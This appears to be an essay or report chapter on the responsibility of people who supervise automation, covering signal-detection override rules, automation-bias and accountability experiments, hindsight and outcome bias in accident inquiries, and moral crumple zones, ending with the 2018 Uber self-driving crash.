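Delegating a task can take more of the responsible person's time than doing it, if monitoring takes long enough. *Computational simulation of adaptation of work strategies in human-robot teams* (IJtsma, 2019) examines this kind of work in space operations. According to Pritchett, who supervised the work, IJtsma found that adding robots to a spacewalk could take up more of the astronauts' time than doing the robots' tasks themselves, because they had to interact with the robots to check the results.

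The robots could still be useful. An astronaut may reasonably spend ten minutes supervising a robot to avoid five minutes of dangerous work, or use a robot to lift something she can't move alone. But a designer who had promised to save the astronauts time would be wrong, and would not discover the mistake by comparing how fast the robot and the astronaut each did the job.

The form of supervision can also affect how long a job takes. A related simulation from the same group covered a repair to the outside of a spacecraft. In one version, an astronaut had to control and monitor a robot throughout its work, which delayed her own inspections and left teammates waiting for her. The mission took 1 hour 26 minutes. In another version, with the same division of tasks, she gave the robot a command and confirmed the result afterwards. This took 1 hour 3 minutes, although she was still responsible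 for the robot's work.

Checking afterwards is enough if the team can still correct a mistake then. If a robot leaves a screw loose, the astronaut can send the robot back to tighten it. But once an aircraft has descended into another's path, it is too late to correct the mistake, so the pilot has to notice the problem while it is developing.

### Whether the person can intervene in time

In 2024 Pritchett proposed two questions to ask before making a person responsible for what automation does. Could the person recognise that it was failing, given the information available at the time and their knowledge of how the automation might use that information? Could they then take control and recover, given a reasonable reaction time and the speed at which the system responds? In other words, the total time needed to detect the failure, react and recover has to be shorter than the time from the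 failure to the harm.

In an invented example, an autopilot fails to level off at 10,000 feet, and no alarm sounds. The aircraft is descending at 20 feet a second and must not go below 9,600 feet because there is other traffic below. The pilot checks the altitude every 15 seconds and last checked just before the failure.

| Time after the failure (invented) | Event | Altitude |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The autopilot fails to level off. | 10,000 feet |
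| 15 seconds | The pilot next looks at the altitude. | 9,700 feet |
| 18 seconds | She recognises the failure. | 9,640 feet |
| 20 seconds | She disconnects the autopilot and begins to level off. | 9,600 feet |
| 30 seconds | The aircraft stops descending. | 9,500 feet |

The pilot takes only five seconds to recognise the problem and respond, but she still goes 100 feet too low. To stay above 9,600 feet, she would have had to look within 10 seconds of the failure. An investigator could say that she should have looked sooner, but even a pilot who looks exactly every 15 seconds will be too late one time in three, if the failure is equally likely to happen at any point between two looks.

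If she looks every 10 seconds, she can always recover. Suppose she has four such functions to watch, each with the same time limit, and each look takes 3 seconds. A full round takes 12 seconds, which is too long. She could safely supervise any one of them, but not all four, even if she did nothing else. Feigh and Pritchett made the same point about function allocation in general when they wrote that designers have to ask whether a person can do all her assigned tasks together, including the coordination, and not just each one by itself.

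The time needed for detection also depends on what the person can see. Pritchett gives the example of checking whether a small electric aircraft has enough charge for its next flight. Someone who looks only at the battery level may miss a shortage or raise a false alarm, because the energy needed also depends on things such as the payload, the wind and the battery's temperature. Checking the level more often would not help much, because the person would still lack that other information.

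Reacting can be quicker than detecting, because the person does not have to work out what has gone wrong. Pritchett notes that an operator's first job is to get back to a stable state, often by disconnecting the automation, and that the operator can diagnose the failure later. This works only if the operator has one action that reliably stops the failure. 737 MAX pilots pulled back on the control column, but this did not stop MCAS.

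An arrangement that fails this test puts the responsible person in a double bind whenever the failure happens, however carefully she monitors. Passing it shows only that she could intervene in time, since she might still be distracted, out of practice or unsure whether she is looking at a failure. The test is also hard to apply to failures that nobody has thought of, because the designer has to estimate how quickly they would cause harm.

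### Coordination as work in later models

The Georgia Tech and Schiphol simulations added monitoring wherever they detected a mismatch. *A Graph-Based Conceptual Modeling Framework to Design for Human–Robot Coordination* (IJtsma and Hargis, 2025; revised November 2026) treats coordination as work that designers can lay out and change. Its model is a network that links functions to the resources they use or produce, including information. For instance, if a rescue robot photographs a damaged corridor, the photograph is a resource that its operator uses to decide whether to send people in.

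The operator's knowledge of the robot is also a resource. She may need to know how much battery power it has left, and someone or something has to keep that knowledge up to date. By including this updating as a function, a designer can see when it competes with the operator's other work and compare ways of doing it, such as having the robot report a low battery or having the operator ask.

IJtsma and Hargis also describe whether each agent is able to perform a function, permitted to perform it and accountable for the outcome. The Schiphol model recorded only execution and responsibility, so it treated a supervisor who could take over a task the same as one who could only watch. If a robot can climb through rubble and its operator can't, she can stop it but can't finish the job herself. Her power to intervene is much less useful if stopping the robot would leave someone trapped.

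IJtsma and Hargis demonstrated the model on one case in disaster robotics. They intend it for exploring designs before anyone builds a prototype, not for verifying or validating them. It can help a designer find the points where an operator will need to check on a robot, but learning whether the operator notices a failure at those points would require tests with real people.

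## How the responsible person decides whether to override

A hospital's computer recommends a dose, and the pharmacist who answers for it thinks it looks a little high. She can change it. But the computer is usually right, so most of the doses that look odd to her are correct, and if she changes a correct dose, she causes the harm herself. Woods feared that people in her position would stop deciding and either accept or reject every recommendation. Signal detection theory describes how she could decide case by case.

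In signal detection theory, a pharmacist's sensitivity is her ability to tell wrong doses from right ones. Her response criterion is the amount of evidence she requires before rejecting a dose, and it depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. A pharmacist who never overrides the machine may be unable to spot wrong doses, or may spot them and think it too risky to act. Training could improve her sensitivity, but it would do little to help if she holds back because her employer punishes overrides.

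Suppose the pharmacist scores each dose by how wrong it looks to her. Wrong doses score higher on average, but the two sets of scores overlap. The usual measure of sensitivity, d-prime, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. If d-prime is 0, she cannot tell wrong doses from right ones. If it is 2, she could put her cutoff halfway between the averages and judge 84% of each kind correctly.

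Suppose the computer gets 2% of doses wrong, or 200 out of 10,000. With the halfway cutoff, she would catch 168 of those but also reject about 1,555 of the 9,800 correct doses, so nine in ten of her overrides would be mistakes. Because wrong doses are so rare, she needs much stronger evidence than the halfway cutoff requires before she overrides.

### The override rule

Let *p* be the probability that the computer is wrong, given everything the pharmacist can see. Let *O* be the cost of overriding a correct dose and *F* the cost of following a wrong one. If she follows the computer, her expected cost is *pF*. If she overrides it, her expected cost is (1 − *p*)*O*, assuming that she finds the right dose whenever the computer has failed to. She should therefore override when *pF* > (1 − *p*)*O*, which means when

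*p* > *O* / (*O* + *F*).

If wrongly overriding the computer and wrongly following it are equally bad for the responsible person, she should override whenever the computer is more likely to be wrong than right. If wrongly overriding is nine times as bad for her, she should override only when the probability that the computer is wrong exceeds 90%.

Before she looks at a dose, the odds that it is wrong are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. If a wrong override and a missed error are equally bad, her evidence has to raise those odds above even, so it must favour error by more than 49 to 1. If a wrong override is nine times as bad, her evidence has to raise the odds above 9 to 1, so it must favour error by more than 441 to 1. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) uses a more general form of this rule that also allows for different rewards for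 being right.

The table shows how a pharmacist with a d-prime of 2 would handle 10,000 doses, 200 of which are wrong. All the figures are invented or calculated from invented ones.

| The more costly mistake for her | Evidence she needs | Wrong doses caught | Correct doses rejected | Patients who get a wrong dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong override (nine times as costly) | 441 to 1 | 4 (2%) | fewer than 1 | 196 |
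| Neither | 49 to 1 | 34 (17%) | 16 | 181 |
| Wrongly following (nine times as costly) | 5.4 to 1 | 112 (56%) | 317 | 405 |

If both mistakes harm patients equally, the hospital should want the pharmacist to give them equal weight. But the rule weighs the consequences for the pharmacist herself, including what her employer will do to her. If she mainly fears having to justify an override, she lets through nearly all the computer's errors. An investigator might call her complacent, although she is following the best policy for someone in her position. If she mainly fears signing for a wrong dose, she catches more than half of the errors but does more harm than good, since only 200 patients would get a wrong dose if nobody checked. Managers can therefore push a rational person towards either of the habits Woods described.

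If the hospital displayed each patient's kidney function beside the dose, and this raised her sensitivity (d-prime) from 2 to 3, she would catch 58% of the errors instead of 17%, assuming missed errors and needless overrides are equally bad. But if she finds the right dose only half the time when she rejects a wrong one, overriding a wrong dose is worth half as much, and the evidence must favour error by 98 to 1 instead of 49 to 1 to justify an override.

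By the same calculation, a check may be worth little to her. When both kinds of mistake cost the same, checking every dose prevents about 19 wrong doses in 10,000, compared with accepting them all. If each mistake costs $1,000, the average check is worth about $1.86. If wrong overrides cost $9,000 instead, it is worth about 18 cents, and a busy pharmacist might reasonably spend her time on something else.

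### A false alarm in a cheese factory

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) analyses a real decision of this kind at a dairy in Israel. Sensors in 30 milk tanks alert the control room when a tank is empty, and the operator then presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a sensor develops a fault and reports a full tank as empty. If the operator flushes that tank, the dairy loses about 5,040 shekels' worth of milk and detergent. He could instead walk to the tank, climb a ladder and look inside. This takes 15 minutes, and if the alert was true, the delay costs 750 shekels.

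Under the override rule, the operator should look only if the probability that the tank still contains milk is above about 13% (750/(750 + 5,040)). Only about one alert in 4,000 is false. Operators estimated that, 90% of the time, they could tell from memory whether a tank was empty. So even when an operator believes that the tank is full, he has only about a 0.2% chance of being right. Douer and colleagues conclude that he should always flush.

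This conclusion assumes that the operator's memory is equally reliable every time. A memory that is right 90% of the time favours a false alert by 9 to 1, and he needs almost 600 to 1, but some memories are much more reliable than others. In a scenario the researchers gave the dairy's staff, the shift supervisor had filled the tank half an hour before the alert, and a full tank normally lasts about four hours. Someone who knew this could well have had strong enough evidence to go and look. The supervisor was out of the room, and the operator flushed the tank. He could also have called the supervisor, which would have been much easier than climbing the ladder, but the calculation leaves out this option. Most of the colleagues who judged the case thought he should have consulted the supervisor.

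### Setting the machine's own criterion

An alarm also has a response criterion, which is how strong a reading must be to set it off. Its designers usually choose the setting that best balances detections and false alarms when the alarm works alone. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, showed mathematically that this setting is not the best one for the alarm and its operator together.

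Sorkin and Woods model an "alerted monitor", such as a pilot or control-room operator who examines the data when an alarm goes off and then confirms or rejects the alarm. The person and the alarm both receive imperfect information about the same process, and their errors are partly correlated. Sorkin and Woods found that the pair's performance depends heavily on how the alarm's criterion for going off fits the way the operator monitors, and that designers could improve it greatly by taking the operator's workload into account.

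Suppose a plant has 100 faults in a year. A cautious alarm setting detects 90 of them and adds 50 false alarms, while a sensitive setting detects 99 and adds 900. If the operator has time to check every alarm and recognises every real fault he checks, he will find more faults with the sensitive setting. But if he can check only 200 alarms and cannot tell in advance which ones matter, he will find all 90 with the cautious setting and only about 20 with the sensitive one. The sensitive setting might still look better in a test without an operator, and he would answer for the roughly 79 faults that it detected and he missed.

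In his 1985 paper, Woods also concluded from this research that the operator does better to treat the machine's output as evidence to combine with his own than as a solution to accept or reject. But a machine with a strong bias towards one answer gives him poor evidence, even if it is a sensitive detector. For example, he learns little from an alarm that goes off for almost everything.

### Measuring how much the person contributes

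When a machine is much better than its user, the best policy leaves the user with little influence. Douer and Meyer's Responsibility Quantification model, or ResQu, expresses that influence as a number between 0 and 1. If *X* is the person's action and *Y* is the machine's classification, the person's share of causal responsibility is

Resp = *H*(*X*|*Y*) / *H*(*X*) = [*H*(*X*,*Y*) − *H*(*Y*)] / *H*(*X*).

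*H* is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. For a choice between two actions with probabilities *q* and 1 − *q*, it equals −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂ (1 − *q*), which is 1 bit for an even chance and 0 for a certainty. *H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about what the person will do before anyone knows the machine's classification, and *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. *H*(*X*,*Y*) is the uncertainty about both together. If the person always copies the machine, no uncertainty remains and her share is 0. For the same reason, the dairy operator's share is 0 if he always flushes. If the person's actions are unrelated to the machine's output, her share is 1.

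In one of Douer and Meyer's cases, a quality inspector works in a factory where 40% of the items are defective. A machine with a d-prime of 2.3 shows a red light for items it classifies as defective and a green light for the rest. The inspector also looks at each item, but her d-prime is only 1. Accepting a defective item costs her somewhat more than rejecting a good one. Under the optimal rule, she rejects about 98.1% of the items with a red light and 1.3% of those with a green one. The light is red 43% of the time, so her decisions have an entropy of about 0.98 bits when the light's color is unknown and 0.12 bits when it is known. Her share of the responsibility is 0.12/0.98, or about 12%.

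In a similar calculation for a weapon system, Douer and Meyer found that the operator's share of the responsibility fell below 20% once the machine's sensitivity was more than double the operator's. The share was the same whether the weapon waited for the operator's approval or went ahead unless the operator stopped it. That result depends on leaving time out of the model. With only a few seconds to act, a slow operator prevents the attack if the weapon needs approval, but allows it if the weapon goes ahead by default.

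ResQu measures how much a person affects what happens, not whether she improves it. An inspector who ignored the light and tossed a coin would have a share of 100%. The model avoids this by assuming that people act optimally, but real people may not. The share is also an average over many decisions. In the rare cases when the inspector overrides the light, her choice determines the outcome, so a share of 12% does not measure her contribution to a particular accident.

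### What people did when the machine was better

Douer and Meyer tested the model on 60 students in Tel Aviv, who played this inspector. Each item appeared as a rectangle on a screen, and defective items were longer on average. The researchers varied how much the lengths of defective and intact items overlapped, which gave half of the students a d-prime of 1 and the other half 2.3. Every student inspected 100 items with a weak machine and 100 with a strong one, and saw after each decision whether it was correct. Students won or lost points, and having more points improved their chances in a prize draw.

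The researchers calculated each student's measured share from the student's decisions with each machine. They also asked the students to rate their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Student's d-prime | Machine's d-prime | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

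The students' behaviour was close to the prediction except when weak inspectors had the strong machine. Those students contributed almost four times as much as they should have, which lowered the d-prime of student and machine together to 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the machine alone. They would have scored better by copying the light, as Woods had warned might happen. They shifted their cutoff towards the machine's answer, but only about half as far as they should have. Earlier research had suggested the same pattern, according to *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022).

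The weak inspectors apparently overestimated their own ability relative to the machine's, but they sensed correctly that they contributed less with the strong machine than with the weak one. Across all the groups, the students' sense of how much they contributed rose and fell with their measured contribution, although it depended more on how good they thought the machine was than on how much they had influenced the results.

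Douer and Meyer then gave 30 other students a d-prime of 1 and two machines with a d-prime of 2.3. One machine was neutral, and the students again contributed too much when they used it (43% against a predicted 12%). The other machine was set to show a red light at the slightest sign of a defect. It caught almost every defective item but also flagged 65% of the good ones, so a red light was right only about half the time, while a green light was right 99% of the time. A student and this machine could together reach a d-prime of at most 1.4, compared with 2.3 with the neutral machine. This agrees with Woods's point that bias can ruin the evidence from a sensitive machine.

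The students sensibly relied on themselves more with the biased machine, and their measured share was 85%, compared with the predicted 73%. Their main mistake was to distrust the green light. After a green light, it made sense to reject an item only if it looked extremely long, but the students rejected items that looked only moderately long.

In these experiments, people overrode good machines too often, which suggests that users don't simply defer to computers. But the students had nothing else to do, the rectangle was in front of them, and nobody would ask them to justify an override. Feeling that they had contributed is also different from being accountable, since none of them answered to anyone for a bad item. A person at work may have to stop another task to find the evidence and then explain what she did with it.

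### How a suggestion changes what people look at

The override rule starts from the evidence a person has, but a machine's suggestion can affect which evidence she gathers. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave 30 airline pilots, who had flown an average of 9,300 hours for airlines, four problems in which bad weather blocked their planned route. Ten had to sketch new routes themselves, and the computer worked out the fuel and arrival time. Another ten could also ask the computer for a route that met limits they set on turbulence and rain. The last ten had both tools, and the computer also suggested a route as soon as the problem appeared.

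The third problem was designed to produce a poor suggestion. The computer treated the weather forecast as certain and suggested an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms over Texas, where storms can grow quickly and unpredictably. One of the ten pilots who had to sketch their own routes chose it, compared with three of the ten who could ask for suggestions and four of the ten who received one automatically. With groups this small, the difference between one and four could easily be chance.

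The pilots' spoken comments as they worked show that nine of the ten who automatically received the computer's suggestion worked out routes on both sides of the storms, compared with five of those who only sketched. So most of them did not accept the suggestion blindly. Several drew a western route but rejected it solely because it had moderate turbulence near the end. They then went back to the computer's route without examining the danger beside it. One of these pilots said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route. In terms of the override rule, these pilots looked much harder for evidence against the alternative than for evidence against the computer's route.

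In the first problem, the pilots who sketched their routes had to choose each leg in turn, and one choice made them look closely at a map that showed the route passing near the storm. Many then considered that the forecast might be wrong and stayed further north. Eighteen of the 20 pilots with access to the computer's suggestions took its route, often after looking only at the national map. Both routes were reasonable, but most of the pilots with access to the suggestions never mentioned that the forecast might be wrong.

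Drawing the route by hand had drawbacks too. In the second problem, four of the ten pilots who sketched went south into a headwind, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three of them had not looked at the winds. In the third, one pilot sketched a route around the whole storm that used 24% more fuel than the better western route. Another built the dangerous eastern route one leg at a time, without any suggestion. Layton and colleagues therefore rejected "overreliance" as an explanation and argued that designers need to learn how each display directs attention. Their study did not test the effect of accountability, and the pilots risked nothing by choosing badly.

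### Whether accountability makes people check

People sometimes follow a machine even when the evidence against it is plain. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

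The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. The students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of these events, while those without it missed 0.18. On six others, the aid recommended a response that the gauges or map contradicted, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average. Only one student never did so. The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%. Unlike the weak inspectors in Tel Aviv, they could have recognised every wrong recommendation by looking at the other instruments. They probably did not look, or gave too little weight to what they saw. Even so, the students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall (88.7 against 83.7).

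Several experiments have found that holding people accountable makes them check the machine, at least when those people are students. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reported that students in a simulated flight task made fewer automation bias errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) also reported less bias among people who felt accountable. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat task. They made more identification errors with an aid that was right 60% of the time than with one that was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable.

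The result was different for professional pilots. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of highly automated airliners fly simulated flights in which they could make both kinds of error. Telling pilots that they were accountable had no significant effect, plausibly because pilots already answer for every flight. But pilots who said afterwards that they felt accountable for their performance checked the automation more and made fewer errors. This comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment, because careful pilots may both feel more accountable and check more.

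The override rule suggests why accountability for accuracy could help. If accountability doubles the cost of both kinds of mistake, the ratio *O*/(*O* + *F*) stays the same, and so does the amount of evidence a person needs to override. But each check is worth twice as much, so she has more reason to make one. The pharmacist's average check would be worth $3.72 instead of $1.86. If her employer made only wrong overrides more costly, she would have less reason to check and would need more evidence to override.

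The experiments held people accountable for accuracy or general performance in tasks where checking was possible and a correct answer existed. They are a fair test of whether people work harder when they expect to explain themselves, but a poor test of the double bind, where a person may be unable to get the evidence, however accountable she is, and others may punish her for either choice.

### Professionals who answer for advice from AI

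Employers and regulators often respond to this problem by reminding professionals that the final decision is theirs. Kupfer et al. (2023) studied people who selected job applicants with the help of an AI system, reminding some that they were responsible for the decision and warning others that the system could make mistakes. The warning led people to check the system's recommendations more thoroughly, but the reminder did not. Only the warning gave people a reason to think that a particular recommendation might be wrong.

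Checking less is sometimes reasonable, because the advice may be better than the professional's own judgement. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a study in which AI assistance raised 40 clinicians' accuracy in examining knee MRI scans from 87.2% to 96.4%, cutting their errors by more than two thirds. A clinician with such a system would usually be right to accept its advice. She would also find it harder to defend an override that went wrong, because others could point out that the system was more accurate than she was.

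Liability can change when a person should override an AI, because it can make either mistake worse for her. Suppose that a doctor considers an unnecessary operation and a missed one equally harmful, and the AI advises against operating. If she expects the risk of a lawsuit to make an unnecessary operation twice as bad, and expects the AI's advice to protect her completely if she follows it, she should operate only when the AI is more than 67% likely to be wrong. Without the threat of a lawsuit, the threshold would be 50%. If she expected to be sued equally for either mistake, it would return to 50%, but every such decision would be more frightening and she would have more reason to order another test.

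This calculation depends on how she expects others to judge her decision, and she may not know what to expect. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla hypothesize two opposing effects on managers who must justify a decision to someone else. Managers may expect that person to value an algorithm's advice because it seems objective, which would make the advice safer to follow. But people tend to judge algorithms more harshly than humans for their errors, so a manager who knows that an algorithm is right 90% of the time may worry that the other person will notice the remaining 10%. A professional who cannot predict which effect will be stronger does not know how large *O* and *F* are, so she cannot work out how much evidence she needs, however well she understands the machine.

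## How blame falls on the person who was nominally in charge

A professional deciding whether to override a machine does not know how the case will end, but the people who later judge her decision usually do. Knowing the outcome affects their judgement in two ways. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision as worse because it turned out badly, even when the person judging it knows everything the decision-maker knew.

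### How knowing the outcome changes the judgement

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) had 20 students rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation. It would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician went ahead. The students gave this decision an average rating of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although they were told to rate the quality of the thinking, which was the same in both versions.

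Each student rated both versions, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it, which probably made the effect look smaller. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people and compared separate groups. Ratings after good and bad outcomes differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, a large effect. The difference was 0.64 even among people who said outcomes should not count. Professionals show the bias too. Woods and colleagues cite a 1991 study in which anaesthetists judged the same care to be substandard when the patient came to harm and acceptable when the patient did not.

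It can be reasonable to take the outcome into account. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision if the person judging it doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. An accident is therefore a good reason to open an inquiry. Investigators show outcome bias when they have established what the operator could see and still think less of her decision because of how it ended.

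Hindsight bias affects investigators' view of what the person in charge could see. Fischhoff (*Hindsight ≠ foresight*, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) gave students a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Students who were not told the result put the chance of a British victory at 33.8% on average, while those told that the British had won put it at 57.2%. Across 24 comparisons, being told that an outcome had occurred roughly doubled the odds people gave it, whether or not it had really happened.

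The reported outcome also changed which facts seemed important to readers. Those who thought the British had won gave more weight to a sentence about British officers learning caution than did those who thought the Gurkhas had won. Similarly, an accident investigator may pick out the one reading that pointed to a fault, although the operator saw it among dozens that did not.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's study, with 890 participants, and two failed ones. Many experiments with other materials have also found hindsight bias, so it is probably real, but its size in any particular inquiry is hard to predict.

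Together, hindsight bias and outcome bias can make either choice look like an error. Suppose a control-room operator thinks a machine is equally likely to be right or wrong, and that wrongly following it would do as much harm as wrongly overriding it, so neither choice is better. If she follows the machine and it was wrong, an investigator whose hindsight bias doubles the odds of what happened will think the machine was 67% likely to be wrong and that she should have overridden it. If she overrides it and it was right, the investigator will think it was 67% likely to be right and that she should have followed it. Outcome bias will make either decision look even worse.

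Woods and colleagues describe an anaesthetist who, on a busy weekend, assigned all the staff to waiting operations, although the general rule was to keep someone free for trauma cases. Reviewers could have called this an error if a badly injured patient had then arrived, but they could also have faulted her for holding someone back if a waiting patient had developed complications. Like the anaesthetist who could order further tests, she faced a goal conflict rather than a double bind.

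Warning people about hindsight bias, or telling them to ignore the outcome, seems to do little good. According to Woods and colleagues, it works better to ask them to explain how each of the other possible outcomes could have happened.

### Why inquiries stop at the operator

Woods and Cook write in *Perspectives on Human Error* that the search for causes tends to stop at the person or group closest to the accident who could have prevented it by acting differently. An operator nearly always fits this description, because organisations put operators there to act.

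In 1947, investigators of military air crashes blamed pilot error because the aircraft could fly, other pilots flew them successfully, and the instruments had shown the information the pilot needed. When Fitts and Jones studied how pilots used their cockpits, they found that pilots quite often misread instruments or operated the wrong control because of the cockpit layout, and usually noticed the mistake in time. Dismissing the pilots who crashed would have left the next ones with the same layout.

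The investigators were right that a different action by the pilot would have prevented each crash, but this is a weak test of fault. A person in a double bind can easily be found at fault this way, since there is often some button that would have prevented the accident. The test leaves out whether she had any way of knowing she should press it.

Woods and colleagues give other reasons why operators get the blame. Operators are present at almost every accident and are formally in charge of safety. Their reasoning is hard to reconstruct, so an investigator who works backwards from the accident tends to stop at the first action that looks wrong. Operators also prevent so many accidents that people come to think the system is safe by design and attribute its rare failures to the operator.

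Like the technicians who corrected the expert system's mistakes, operators who work around a clumsy device can hide its faults. Woods and colleagues cite a review of six months of incidents in one medical service. When a badly designed computer had contributed to an incident, the hospital rarely considered the computer in its own inquiries and focused on how staff could work around it.

Woods and colleagues accept that some actions are plainly wrong, and warn that "designer error" and "management error" can also end an inquiry too early. Designers and managers, too, have limited knowledge, tight budgets and conflicting goals. But if investigators explain everyone's behaviour by the pressures on them, nobody may seem to be at fault. That is acceptable in an inquiry meant only to prevent the next accident. A court, however, has to decide who must pay or go to prison, so it needs some standard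 for what a person in that position should have done.

### Moral crumple zones and legal sponges

Elish coined the term in the title of *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) by analogy with a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When a complex automated system fails, a person working with it may absorb the blame, even though she had limited control over it. Elish writes that this "protects the integrity of the technological system" at that person's expense, and it can happen without anyone intending it.

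One of her examples is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the reactor's water level, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogging that started the trouble and had kept the reactor running. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The presidential commission found problems throughout the organisation, but also wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

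A related claim is that airline pilots serve as "legal sponges" (or "liability sponges", in Elish's similar phrase), who soak up liability for accidents that others helped to cause. *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (Elish and Hwang, 2015) supports this idea with a history of the autopilot. In 1947, an American military aircraft crossed the Atlantic under automatic control while most of the crew played cards and read. Automation took over more of the flying in the following decades, but responsibility for accidents remained focused on pilots. This history doesn't show that pilots received more blame than they deserved, because in many of those aircraft they could still see what the autopilot was doing and switch it off.

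Both phrases describe who gets blamed after an accident, while a double bind concerns what the person could do beforehand, so one can occur without the other. The captain of SAS Flight 751 lost part of his effective authority when a function he had never heard of increased the thrust, but the public praised him. A supervisor who could easily have prevented an accident may still take too much of the blame if the company that made her job harder escapes it.

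The two claims therefore need different evidence. Showing that an operator was a moral crumple zone requires comparing her share of the blame with her share of the control, and making the same comparison for the managers and designers. Showing that she was in a double bind requires evidence of what she could see and do at the time, and evidence that others could have faulted her for either choice.

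### How people divide blame between humans and machines

Experiments should be able to detect whether the nearest human tends to absorb blame. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) gave people hypothetical cases in which a car killed a pedestrian. A human and a machine shared control of the car, and the researchers varied which one drove and which one could step in.

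When only the human or only the machine made a mistake, people put more blame on whichever had made it. When both made mistakes, for instance when the machine drove towards a pedestrian and the human failed to intervene, people blamed the human more than the machine. Awad and colleagues worried that juries would therefore react too weakly to defects in automated cars.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in office work. Across four experiments, about 1,800 people read about a two-member team that processed bank loans and made a harmful mistake. It was unclear which member had caused the mistake. In some versions the human's teammate was an AI, and in others it was another person. Participants then rated the human's responsibility on a 100-point scale, either imagining themselves in that role or judging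 someone else.

| Mistake | Participants in the experiment | Whom they judged | Responsibility with an AI teammate | Responsibility with a human teammate | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 302 | Themselves | 47.8 | 40.8 | 0.24 |
| Falsification and irresponsible lending | 602, shared with the next row | Someone else | 65.6 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
| Filing error | Same experiment | Someone else | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |
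| Irresponsible lending | 296 | Themselves | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
| Discrimination | 601, shared with the next row | Someone else | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |
| Discrimination | Same experiment | Themselves | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |

In every comparison, people held the human more responsible when the teammate was an AI. In the last experiment, people rated themselves about 9 points less responsible than they rated someone else, but having an AI teammate raised their self-ratings by about 10 points, roughly cancelling out their usual leniency toward themselves.

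Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to autonomy. People generally blame someone less if orders or a narrow role left them little choice, and participants saw the AI as having less freedom to choose than a person has. A person in a double bind may have had as little freedom as the machine but does not get the same excuse.

Other studies have found the opposite. Nyilasy and colleagues cite research in which people readily blamed an algorithm after an error, or blamed an AI more than a person for the same error. The studies may disagree partly because they asked different questions. People may judge a machine working alone more harshly than a person working alone who makes the same mistake, perhaps because they distrust the machine. When they have to divide responsibility within a team, they may look for the member who was supposed to be in charge, which is the human. This explanation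 fits the results, but a single experiment that asked both questions about the same mistake would test it better.

The evidence for a human crumple zone is strongest when both partners erred or nobody can tell which one did. This evidence comes from people who read short stories and had nothing at stake. Nyilasy and colleagues did not register their predictions in advance, and they set all four of their experiments in bank lending. Their main comparison was between kinds of teammate, so it cannot show whether people would excuse a supervisor who had no practical way to stop the machine.

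### Two crashes and two legal outcomes

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. Federal investigators found that the driver had spent about a third of the trip looking down, and that her phone had been streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before the impact.

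The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and did not predict that she would cross the car's path. It identified the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but delayed braking for a second, because Uber wanted to avoid sudden stops for false alarms. An alert sounded about 0.2 seconds before the car hit her. Uber had also disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking while its own system was driving and, some months earlier, had cut the crew from two people to one.

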